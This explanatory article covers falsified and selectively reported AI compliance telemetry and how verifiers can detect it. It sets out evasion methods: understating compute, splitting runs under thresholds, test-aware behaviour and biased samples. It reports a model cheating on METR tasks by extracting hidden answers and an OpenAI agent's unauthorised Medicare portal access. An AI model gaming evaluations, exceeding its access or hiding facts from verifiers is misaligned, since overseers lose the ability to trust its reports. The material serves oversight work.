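# Falsified and selectively reported compliance telemetry from AI developers, and how verifiers can detect it

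## What compliance telemetry is and who writes it

Compliance telemetry is the stream of machine-generated records that people outside an AI company use to judge whether it follows the rules. It includes training logs, measurements of the computing used to make a model, evaluation results, logs of an AI agent's actions, and incident reports. The developer is the company that builds or runs the AI system. The verifier is whoever checks the developer's claims, such as a regulator, an auditor, another state or a customer.

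The developer normally owns the machines and software that produce these records. It can therefore alter, invent or omit a record, and a verifier who sees only the record may be unable to tell. This is why it matters who wrote each entry, meaning the person, program or device that created it and could have created a different one. The falsifier may be management, an employee covering a mistake, a supplier, or the monitored AI system itself if it can access its own logs.

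### The records that the law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has record-keeping requirements in two places. Article 12 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk, track the system after its sale, and monitor its operation.

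For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, Article 12 requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It has no such list for other high-risk systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, which leaves much of the choice to the developer. Article 12 also does not require that logs be protected against later alteration.

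None of this binds anyone yet, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, published by the law firm William Fry on 3 December 2026, gives the same dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

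The Act's other set of duties, now in force, covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and agents. According to Legal 500, the documentation duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce risks, secure the model, and document and report serious incidents. In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing answers that more than 30 companies had written about their own safety and security measures, in response to questions it sent in late August, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report.

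Two American states impose similar reporting duties. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations (quoted in O'Keefe and Frazier 2026, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*). As enacted in 2025, it requires developers of these models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. In both states the deadline depends on what the developer knew and when, so the developer also holds the records that would show whether a report was late.

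### A declaration just under the line

The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model presents systemic risk when its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the elementary additions and multiplications that chips perform) in total. The developer must notify the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body, within two weeks of meeting that threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The developer may contest the presumption, though staying under the threshold is simpler. To contest it, the developer must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

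Take an invented developer with 10,000 AI chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. Over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) the chips run at 40% utilisation, meaning that they perform 40% of the operations they could in principle perform. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

The developer declares one training run of 0.9 × 10^25. That is just under the threshold, so it sends no notification.

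At the stated utilisation, the declared run would have occupied the whole cluster for about 26 of the 90 days. The other 2.2 × 10^25 operations have no explanation in the declaration, which does not make the declaration false. The chips may have spent the remaining time answering customers' requests or training several smaller models, each honestly below the line. Or they may have gone on training the declared model, in which case the true figure is more than three times the declared one. A verifier holding only the number 0.9 × 10^25 cannot tell these cases apart. (California's threshold would not come into play in any of them, since even the full total is less than a third of 10^26.)

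The EU accepts two ways of estimating training compute. A developer can track how many chips ran and how heavily they were used, or it can calculate the number of operations from the model's architecture and the amount of training. It must keep a record of the method it used. Both methods start from figures that the developer supplies.

### From event to verdict

The declared figure comes near the end of a long process. The table traces one chip log entry from the computation to the regulator.

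| Stage | What happens | Who writes | Who could change the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A chip performs part of a training step | Nobody yet | The developer chooses what runs, and so what there is to record |
| Logger or sensor | A program reads the chip's activity counter once a minute and writes a line | The developer's software, reading a counter that the chip maker designed | Administrators of the machine, the supplier of the chip's control software, an AI agent with access to the machine |
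| Collector | A central server gathers the lines from all 10,000 chips and stores them | The developer's infrastructure team, or a cloud company | Anyone with write access to the store |
| Summary | A script or an employee assigns the lines to training runs and adds them up | The developer's engineers or compliance staff | The same people and their managers |
| Automated compliance system | Software compares 0.9 × 10^25 with 10^25 and returns a finding of compliance | The tool, as its vendor built it and its operator configured it | The vendor, and whoever controls the configuration |
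| Regulator | An official reads the finding and accepts or questions it | The regulator's staff | The regulator's staff; the developer can no longer alter the copy they hold |

At one line per chip per minute, 90 days produce about 1.3 billion lines. No official will read them, which is why the summary exists. Writing it takes more judgement than any other stage, because somebody has to decide which jobs on the cluster belonged to "the training run". The Commission's rule is broad. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the count includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic training data, fine-tuning and other work that improves the model's capabilities. An employee who files a month of synthetic-data generation under "research" lowers the total without changing the log, and honest staff could do the same by mistake.

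The path also doesn't always reach its last stage. No notification is due below the threshold, so in the example the figure stays in the developer's files unless the AI Office asks for it. Until someone outside the company has a copy, the developer can rewrite the records at every stage from the logger onwards so that they agree.

For an AI agent the stages are the same, but the event is an action such as sending an email or deleting a file. Commercial products already cover most of these stages. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the product's vendor, describes one that builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting operational data from programs. The software records an agent's work as a tree of "spans", each representing one unit of work, such as a tool call. It then adds the spans to a ledger, attaches a cryptographic fingerprint, and assembles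 evidence packages matched to particular articles of the AI Act, including Article 12. Naik and colleagues write that observability of this kind provides "immutable ground truth". "Immutable" is defensible if the fingerprints work as designed, but "ground truth" does not follow, because a fingerprint covers whatever the logger emitted, and the logger runs on the customer's machines.

### Handing the verdict to software

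An automated compliance system is software that reads such records and returns a finding of compliance or non-compliance with little or no human work. The legal case for it comes largely from a working paper by O'Keefe and Frazier. They use "automated compliance" to mean the hypothesis that future AI systems will be able to carry out many core compliance tasks, such as running safety evaluations, compiling transparency reports, watching for incidents and disclosing them to regulators. Law professor Paul Ohm had gone further a few months earlier in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), arguing that most of what the AI Act demands is reading, summarising and writing, and that AI will push the cost of such work close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the compliance burden to remain, for example where safety testing needs human testers or rules impose a waiting period.

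Both works are mainly about the cost of using a machine to turn information into a report or a finding, and they say much less about whether the information was right. *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier's shorter version of the argument in Lawfare, does note that regulated firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. It suggests that AI tools may help. That seems plausible where the cause is carelessness or expense, but less so where a developer falsifies the data on purpose.

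False input does the most damage under O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal to reward firms for using such tools. If a regulator has approved a compliance tool, a firm that uses it properly might receive fewer or less invasive inspections, or a rebuttable presumption in enforcement proceedings that it complied. A statute might even treat use of the tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. O'Keefe and Frazier say the law should deny this safe harbour to firms that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, or that knowingly manipulated it into a false finding, and that the tools should ideally be robust to manipulation.

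The condition is right, but a regulator can deny the safe harbour only after learning that the input was misleading. The tool's finding will not reveal this, because the tool used that same input. Inspections might reveal it, but the rewards on offer include fewer inspections. Such a regime would therefore need a check on the input that does not depend on the tool, and that check would have to continue for firms with a clean record of automated findings.

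O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest "automatability triggers", clauses under which a rule takes effect only once software can apply it accurately and cheaply. Their sample clause would have a government official certify a tool that decides whether a given model falls under the law. The tool's false positive and false negative rates could be at most 1% each, and its price at most $10,000 per model, though these figures are only illustrative. Error rates depend on the test cases, so rates measured on honest submissions would not show how often the tool errs when a developer chooses its submission in order to pass.

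*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) approaches the same software from the engineering side. It divides an automated compliance system into an Inspector, which diagnoses whether an AI system complies, and a Mechanic, which fixes the problems the Inspector finds. The paper starts with three requirements for the Inspector's input.

Compliance telemetry must cover every aspect of the AI system that bears on compliance. If a relevant fact is missing, the Inspector may label a non-compliant system compliant, and the Mechanic will then leave the defect unfixed. Marino and Lane consider this error especially serious, so they prioritize a low rate of false findings of compliance over a low rate of false alarms.

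Telemetry must be concurrent, reflecting the system's present state, because information even a fraction of a second out of date is said to raise the risk of error. This is a serious constraint for an agent in live use, but for a training run that ended last month, freshness matters less than whether anyone has altered the files since.

The third requirement is that the information be attestable, meaning that when it comes from a source the checker does not trust, there is a way to verify its accuracy, sometimes without seeing the underlying material. Marino and Lane think the first two requirements look technically feasible, though laborious, but they follow earlier work in calling this one an open problem. The untrusted sources they have in mind are outside suppliers, such as the providers of a training dataset. When a regulator runs the Inspector, the developer is also an untrusted source,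 and it supplies nearly all the information.

### Integrity, truthfulness and completeness

A record can fail a verifier in three ways, and each needs a different defence. Suppose a developer's file records that a model refused 97% of dangerous requests in a safety test on 3 March.

The record has integrity if it has not changed since its writer created it. If the file held 79% in March and somebody edited it in June, it no longer has integrity.

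The record is truthful if the model refused 97% of the requests. If the testing program miscounts, or someone has set it to print 97% regardless of the results, the record is untruthful, even though its integrity may be perfect.

The file is complete if it contains every event that belongs in it. If the developer ran the test five times that week and kept only the best result, the 97% is true and unaltered but still misleading.

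Completeness concerns whether any entries are missing within one kind of information. It is narrower than Marino and Lane's demand for comprehensive input, which concerns whether every relevant kind of information is included. For example, a file on a hiring tool that omits how humans oversee it is not comprehensive. Completeness is hard to check because the remaining entries may not reveal that one is missing. In the running example, a chip log with lines for only 3,000 of the 10,000 chips could look flawless to anyone who did not know how many chips there were.

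Proposals for trustworthy records often use three tools from cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information. One is the hash, a fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, the formula that Traccia uses, produces a hash usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A verifier who has kept the hash can therefore detect any later change to the file without having stored the file.

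A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a file using a secret key. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature fits that exact file and key. A valid signature shows that a person or program with access to the secret key signed the file's contents. If the developer holds the secret key, it can also produce a valid signature for a false file.

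A commitment fixes data before anyone else sees it. The developer hashes the file together with a long random number and publishes the hash. Later it gives the file and the random number to the verifier, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a file that has few plausible values, such as one containing only a figure for training compute, by hashing each value until one matched.

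In the running example, the developer could publish a commitment to its chip log every evening. If the AI Office asked for the log on day 200, the developer could not rewrite day 40 undetected to fit a declaration of 0.9 × 10^25, because the rewritten file would no longer match the commitment published that day. This protects the integrity of day 40's log from that evening onwards. It would not reveal that a monitoring program had written 4% earlier in the day for a chip running at 40%, or that the program had left lines out, which can happen even in a correctly signed log.

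## Ways of falsifying a record before it is checked

A developer that breaks a rule but wants to look compliant will usually keep filing records, and will try to make them look ordinary. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large AI training runs, calls such a developer a "covert adversary", meaning a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A covert adversary submits records it expects to pass, so a normal-looking record is only weak evidence of compliance.

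A developer can falsify a record at any stage between the event and the summary that reaches the regulator, and the stage determines what a verifier could find later.

| Where the falsehood enters | What the verifier sees | Which property fails | What trace could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system behaves differently during measurement | A genuine pass | None, strictly: the result is true of the test but not of ordinary use | A different result when someone measures the system in ordinary use |
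| Someone alters the sensor or logger | An ordinary log, with valid signatures | Truthfulness, or completeness if the logger skips events | Conflict with another measurement of the same events; a changed logging program |
| Someone invents, rewrites or backdates entries | A consistent file | Truthfulness if the entry or its date is invented; integrity if someone rewrote it | Older copies, impossible dates, missing by-products, repeated text |
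| Someone presents one thing as another | Real measurements under a wrong label | Truthfulness of the label | Model files that do not match; a training run that starts where another ended |
| The summary misstates the entries | A plausible total or conclusion | Truthfulness of the summary | A different answer when someone recalculates it from the entries |

### Volkswagen's two settings

A company can change the event being recorded instead of altering the record. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars sold in the United States for model years 2009 to 2015. American law limits a new car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. Carmakers show compliance in a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers and the driver follows a published schedule of speeds.

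In a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described Volkswagen software that tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the official test, the engine's computer ran the emission controls in full. Otherwise it used a second setting that weakened them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the compliant level. Under American law, such a mechanism is a defeat device. The EPA counted about 482,000 affected cars in the United States, and Volkswagen soon put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

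The laboratory results could have passed every check on the record itself. They were true, because the cars emitted little on the rollers, and nobody needed to edit them or leave any out. But the claim that the same car would behave the same way on the road was false. A verifier could confirm that a test record was intact, truthful and complete and still reach the wrong conclusion about the product.

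Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit. They installed portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, mostly in California. Their results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the routes.

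The road tests did not reveal the cause. Hills, cold weather and heavy loads can raise any diesel car's emissions, and Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions explained the results. In December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California's regulator tested updated cars in 2015 and found only a limited improvement. None of the technical problems Volkswagen had suggested accounted for the emissions. The regulators then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the high emissions. The company admitted the defeat device in September 2015, about 16 months after the university published its results. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents.

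An AI developer could produce a similar gap by applying stricter safety filters to an evaluator's account than to ordinary customers' accounts. The evaluator's log would correctly show that the system refused 97% of dangerous requests. But the gap would not prove that the developer arranged it, because some language models can recognise that they are being tested and might behave better without being told to. Like the regulators in 2014, the verifier would then have a discrepancy and a supplier with an innocent explanation for it.

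The verifier can at least repeat the test on a public chatbot by opening an ordinary account, but not on a model that the developer uses only inside the company.

### Altered loggers and missing chips

The invented developer in the previous section declared 0.9 × 10^25 operations, but its chips performed 3.1 × 10^25. To make the chip log for the whole cluster match the declared figure, the developer would have to lower the recorded average utilisation from 40% to about 12%.

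If the logging program wrote the lower figures from the start, the log would contain a line for every chip and every minute, and the program could sign each line correctly. A search for later edits would find nothing. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as an electricity meter showing that the chips drew far more power than lightly used chips would. The altered logging program might also survive on the machines, in a backup or in the history of the company's source code.

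A bug can leave the same evidence as falsification. If a program misreads the chip's counter, its log won't match the electricity meter either, and it may understate the amount of computing every time. The mismatch shows that the log is wrong, but the verifier needs further evidence to show fraud, such as a record of who changed the program and what reason they gave.

A developer could also keep some chips unlogged without tampering with the logger. Shavit's proposal addresses a developer that secretly acquires chips and declares a smaller total to inspectors. The logs from the declared chips could all be accurate, so examining them more closely would not reveal the undeclared ones. Shavit therefore proposes that the countries that produce AI chips track every chip through the supply chain.

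### Changing the file afterwards

Rewriting an entry is difficult when copies of it exist. An employee who lowers the utilisation figures for day 40 must also change the daily total, the backup and any report that used the original figures. The employee cannot change a copy that the cloud company or the regulator holds.

Inventing an entry creates a different problem for the falsifier, because real events have by-products. A safety test uses computing time and leaves behind the model's answers, error messages and perhaps an email from the engineer who had to restart it. An invented result has none of these unless someone invents them too. A verifier who asks for only the final percentage will not see that they are missing.

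A backdated document may mention something that did not yet exist on its stated date. If a test report is dated 3 March but names a model version built in April, either the date or the version is wrong. The explanation may be innocent, such as someone correcting a typing error in an old file and saving it under the original date. A nightly commitment to the full set of test reports would expose a report that someone added to the March set later.

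### Several runs or one

Records can also mislead through their labels, even when every measurement is accurate. The invented developer could report its 3.1 × 10^25 operations as four separate runs of about 0.78 × 10^25 each. All four would fall under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and each figure would match the chip log.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If each of the last three runs started with the weights from the run before it, the developer trained one model in four stages. The EU's threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute, so calling the stages separate runs would not exempt it. If each run started afresh and produced a different model, the developer could have declared the four runs honestly.

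The weights are therefore the most useful trace. In Shavit's design, each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, and would have to match each saved copy to a transcript. A transcript that began with another run's final weights would show that the two runs were connected. Starting from existing weights is normal practice, so the connection alone would not be suspicious, but it would be evidence of falsification if the developer had declared the runs unrelated.

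The same kind of mislabelling can affect a safety evaluation. The developer might test a cautious version of a model and release a less cautious one under the same name. The test result would be accurate for the version tested. A verifier could compare a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the released weights if it could establish which weights the public service was running. Even then, a mismatch might reflect a routine update between the test and the release, so the developer would need to specify which version its report covered.

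A false summary is simpler to expose. If a developer reports that a model refused 97% of dangerous requests but the individual results show 79%, anyone with the results can find the error by counting. Developers can often give legitimate reasons for withholding these results, which may contain dangerous requests and trade secrets. The verifier then has to trust the summary or find a confidential way to check it. A summary can also misstate the evidence because someone wrote the conclusion first, which is one of the allegations against Delve.

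### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for preparing security and privacy compliance documents. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Many of its customers want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Businesses often ask for one before they trust a supplier with their data.

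In March 2026 DeepDelver (2026), a pseudonymous author who claimed to work for a Delve client, accused the company in *Delve* of inventing evidence and drafting the auditors' conclusions itself. The post drew on leaked audit reports and the experience of several clients. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the investigation alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, sharing paragraphs, grammatical errors and nonsensical descriptions, with only the client's name and logo changed. Draft reports allegedly contained test procedures and conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence.

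DeepDelver also described using the product. The platform allegedly supplied minutes for board meetings that never took place, three ready-made security incidents and ten default risks, all of which a client could accept with a click. A public "trust page" showing the client's security measures was ready at the first login and did not change as the work progressed. It listed a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) and data-recovery exercises that the author's company had never carried out. According to DeepDelver, the platform's AI assistant flagged the evidence on the platform as insufficient more than half the time.

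Delve denies the allegations. In its first reply, it described its templates as "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for reviewing, changing and completing them. In April, Delve called the posts a mixture of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and cited more than 600 automated tests that it said the author had ignored. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought the service under false pretences and stolen company data, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. He conceded a problem with quality but not fabrication, saying that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard" and offering customers free repeat audits and a new network of auditors.

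The similarity between reports is the most striking allegation, but the allegation that auditors' conclusions were written before the evidence existed may be stronger. Delve attributes the similarity to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Templates could explain much of it, since companies that adopt the same policies will describe their controls similarly, and a grammatical mistake in a template will reappear in every copy. Templates don't explain the early conclusions, which would be much harder to defend than repeated wording if investigators confirmed the dates of the drafts and found that the auditors had signed them without doing their own tests.

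How DeepDelver obtained the reports does not establish whether they are genuine, because an attacker could steal authentic documents and a sincere whistleblower could misunderstand them. An investigator could compare the leaked files with the copies clients received, then ask the auditors for the notes and test results behind each opinion.

The case also makes it harder to say who wrote a false record. DeepDelver admits that the author's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them. If the rest of the account is also right, Delve supplied the false text, the client accepted it and an accounting firm approved the result. Each could blame the others, and someone who received only the finished report could not tell how little checking was done at each step.

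A client or its customers would ordinarily see one report at a time, and a single report built from a template might look reasonable. The leak allegedly allowed people to compare hundreds. A regulator that receives similar documents from many developers could make that comparison routinely. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that companies relying on SOC 2 reports be curious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents.

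The coverage from spring 2026 reports no finding against Delve by a court, regulator or accountancy board. Mondaq describes the situation as "still unfolding", and Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, says he has not independently verified the claims. According to The Tech, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, but that was an investor's business decision. The unproven allegations concern a compliance vendor rather than an AI developer's reports to a regulator.

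Other companies face the same incentives. The Journal of Accountancy warns that firms often sign SOC reports within days or weeks, and that accountants may compromise their independence if they accept unrealistic deadlines or take work from a platform that promises its customers favourable outcomes. An AI developer that buys compliance software and an audit as a package could create the same conflict of interest.

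### The evidence on AI developers

No court or regulator appears to have publicly found that a frontier AI developer falsified compliance telemetry. Shavit's paper analyses what a determined cheat might do but documents no actual cases.

The nearest well-known case involved LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta announced a high ranking there for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation and differed from the version Meta released for download. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. The votes were real, but readers could have attributed them to the wrong model. A regulator faces the same risk when it receives test results without a reliable way to identify the system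 tested.

How reassuring is the lack of a proven regulatory case? That depends on how likely a verifier would have been to discover one. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that a particular developer has falsified its records. If verifiers would catch such falsification 90% of the time, hearing that they have found nothing should reduce the belief to about 2%. If they would catch it only 5% of the time, the belief should fall only to about 19%. (These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes no false accusations.)

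The rate at which AI developers' falsified records are detected is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. Developers hold most of the records, and many of their legal duties are recent. Volkswagen's defeat device went undetected for years even though the car industry had long-established government tests. Outsiders eventually found the discrepancy because they could drive the cars, but they have no comparable access to a training run in a private data centre.

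None of this is evidence that any particular developer has cheated. A developer whose records are honest may still have no convincing way to show that to outsiders.

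## Selective reporting of true results

A developer can mislead a verifier by choosing which true results to disclose. For example, it might run a safety test five times and report only the best score. Selective reporting is harder to condemn than fabrication because every report leaves something out, and developers often have good reasons for what they omit.

### The best of many attempts

Test scores vary by chance. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests in the long run, and its developer tests it on 400 such requests picked at random. The score will usually land within a few points of 90%, because its standard deviation, a measure of random spread, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points.

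Suppose the developer repeats the test with 400 fresh requests each time and reports only the highest score. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of N scores will on average exceed the true level by a number of standard deviations that depends only on N. For 27 attempts, that number is about 2.

| Attempts | Average excess of the best score | Average best score in the example | Chance that at least one attempt reaches 93% |
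|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 90.8% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 91.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 92.3% | 21% |
| 27 | 2.00s | 93.0% | 48% |
| 50 | 2.25s | 93.4% | 70% |

If a rule sets a pass mark of 93%, this model should fail, and in a single test it almost always would. After 27 attempts, the developer has a nearly even chance of getting at least one genuine pass. A longer test helps because it reduces s. With 40,000 requests per attempt, the best of 27 would overstate the refusal rate by only about 0.3 points.

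The same arithmetic applies to 27 variants of a model if they are equally good. If some variants are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real, and testing is meant to find the best one. The main dispute about best-of-N reporting in AI is largely about how much of the lead is luck.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, the LMArena leaderboard on which Meta's experimental Llama 4 model ranked highly. It scores models using users' head-to-head votes, which it calls "battles". In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, mostly AI companies and research labs. They reported that a few developers could test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. In a sample of battles from January to March 2025, they identified 27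 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

The researchers counted Meta's private variants but could not see their final scores. The count therefore shows that Meta had many chances to pick a lucky score, but not that luck produced its published ranking.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect directly by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena without saying that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that its lead author and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

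LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It noted that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but best-of-N selection exploits such noise. LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points to the best score, far less than the 100 or more that it said the paper claimed.

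The paper's simulated gains are its weakest evidence. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the table above, the first figure implies an s of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the two figures require different spreads. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out LMArena's objections, argues that the researchers' choice of spread determined the result and that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants.

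Two better estimates of s are about 5, based on LMArena's 11 points, and about 11, based on the margins of error in the test with identical copies, if those are the usual 95% margins. With these values of s, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain roughly 10 to 22 points from luck. That is much less than 100, but a gap of 17 points was enough to put four models between two identical copies.

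LMArena added that this advantage fades as users cast new votes, because those votes played no part in the selection. Its policy of 8 September 2025 still lets developers test several variants and receive the results in private, but a model tested before release now has a preliminary score until it collects enough fresh votes (LMArena, 2025). The fresh votes correct for luck in the published score, but the results of the variants that the developer dropped remain undisclosed. A safety test filed with a regulator receives no new votes, so a lucky result will stand until someone repeats the test.

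### Scoring rules, periods and boundaries

A developer that runs a test only once may still have several true scores to choose from. These scores can be far apart, as METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI models, showed when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

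The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. Excluding them raised it to 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

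The case shows how much discretion an evaluator has in scoring. METR did not use that discretion to deceive, since it published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. But if a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 48 hours, a developer that chose its scoring rule after seeing the results could place the same model above or below the threshold using an honestly calculated figure.

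A company can also choose which period to report. Suppose its agent wrongly deletes customers' files nine times in the first quarter and, after a repair, once in the second. A report on the second quarter alone would be accurate, and it might be more useful than a report on both quarters to a customer deciding whether to use the repaired agent. A regulator assessing how well the company tests its agents before release would need the first quarter too.

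Sometimes the rule itself permits the omission. *Position* (Wasi, Islam et al., 2026) proposes a machine-readable label for AI systems that would include their energy use. The label must give the energy used in the final training run of the released version, while experiments and earlier versions are optional. This keeps the label easy to complete, but a developer could comply fully and still leave out most of the energy it used. If the invented developer from earlier sections spent 0.9 × 10^25 of its 3.1 × 10^25 operations on the final run and the rest on experiments, the compulsory figure would cover only about 29% of the computing.

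### A sample that looks fair

The full data set is often too large or too sensitive to give to a verifier, so the developer may offer a sample instead. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) considers a company that publishes some of its decisions about people to show that it treats two groups equally. An auditor then compares the share of each group that received a favourable decision.

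A company could close the gap between the groups by adjusting how many approvals and refusals it publishes from each. A crude selection would leave traces. For example, the published applicants' incomes might no longer resemble those of applicants in general. Fukuchi and colleagues showed that a computer can instead search for a sample that appears fair while staying as close as possible to the original population.

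In one experiment they simulated 1,000 loan decisions in which approval rates differed by 20 percentage points between two groups. The chosen sample of 200 showed a gap of less than 10 points. The auditor had 200 independent records from the same population and knew that income was the feature that mattered. But with the settings most favourable to the company, the auditor's statistical tests flagged the chosen samples only about 5% of the time, the same rate as for honest samples. The researchers found a similar pattern in real records of Florida defendants whom a program had scored for their risk of reoffending, where the best of the chosen samples resembled the auditor's reference records as closely as random samples did.

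Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that such fraud is very difficult to detect in practice, but their auditor's independent records described the applicants without including the company's decisions about them. With those decisions, the auditor could have calculated the gap directly. The simulated approval rates were 50% and 70%. In a sample of 200 decisions selected at random rather than by the company, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the auditor would usually detect the true gap of 20 points.

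A regulator would face the same problem if a developer offered it 1,000 of an AI agent's million logged sessions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifiable audits among unsolved technical problems.

### When OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach

A developer that intends to disclose an event still has to decide when. On 24 September 2026, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregated data on healthcare use, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

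Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give most of the dates, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
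| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He apologised and said it should have told them much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. These dates show a delay, but they don't show that anyone intended to conceal the breach.

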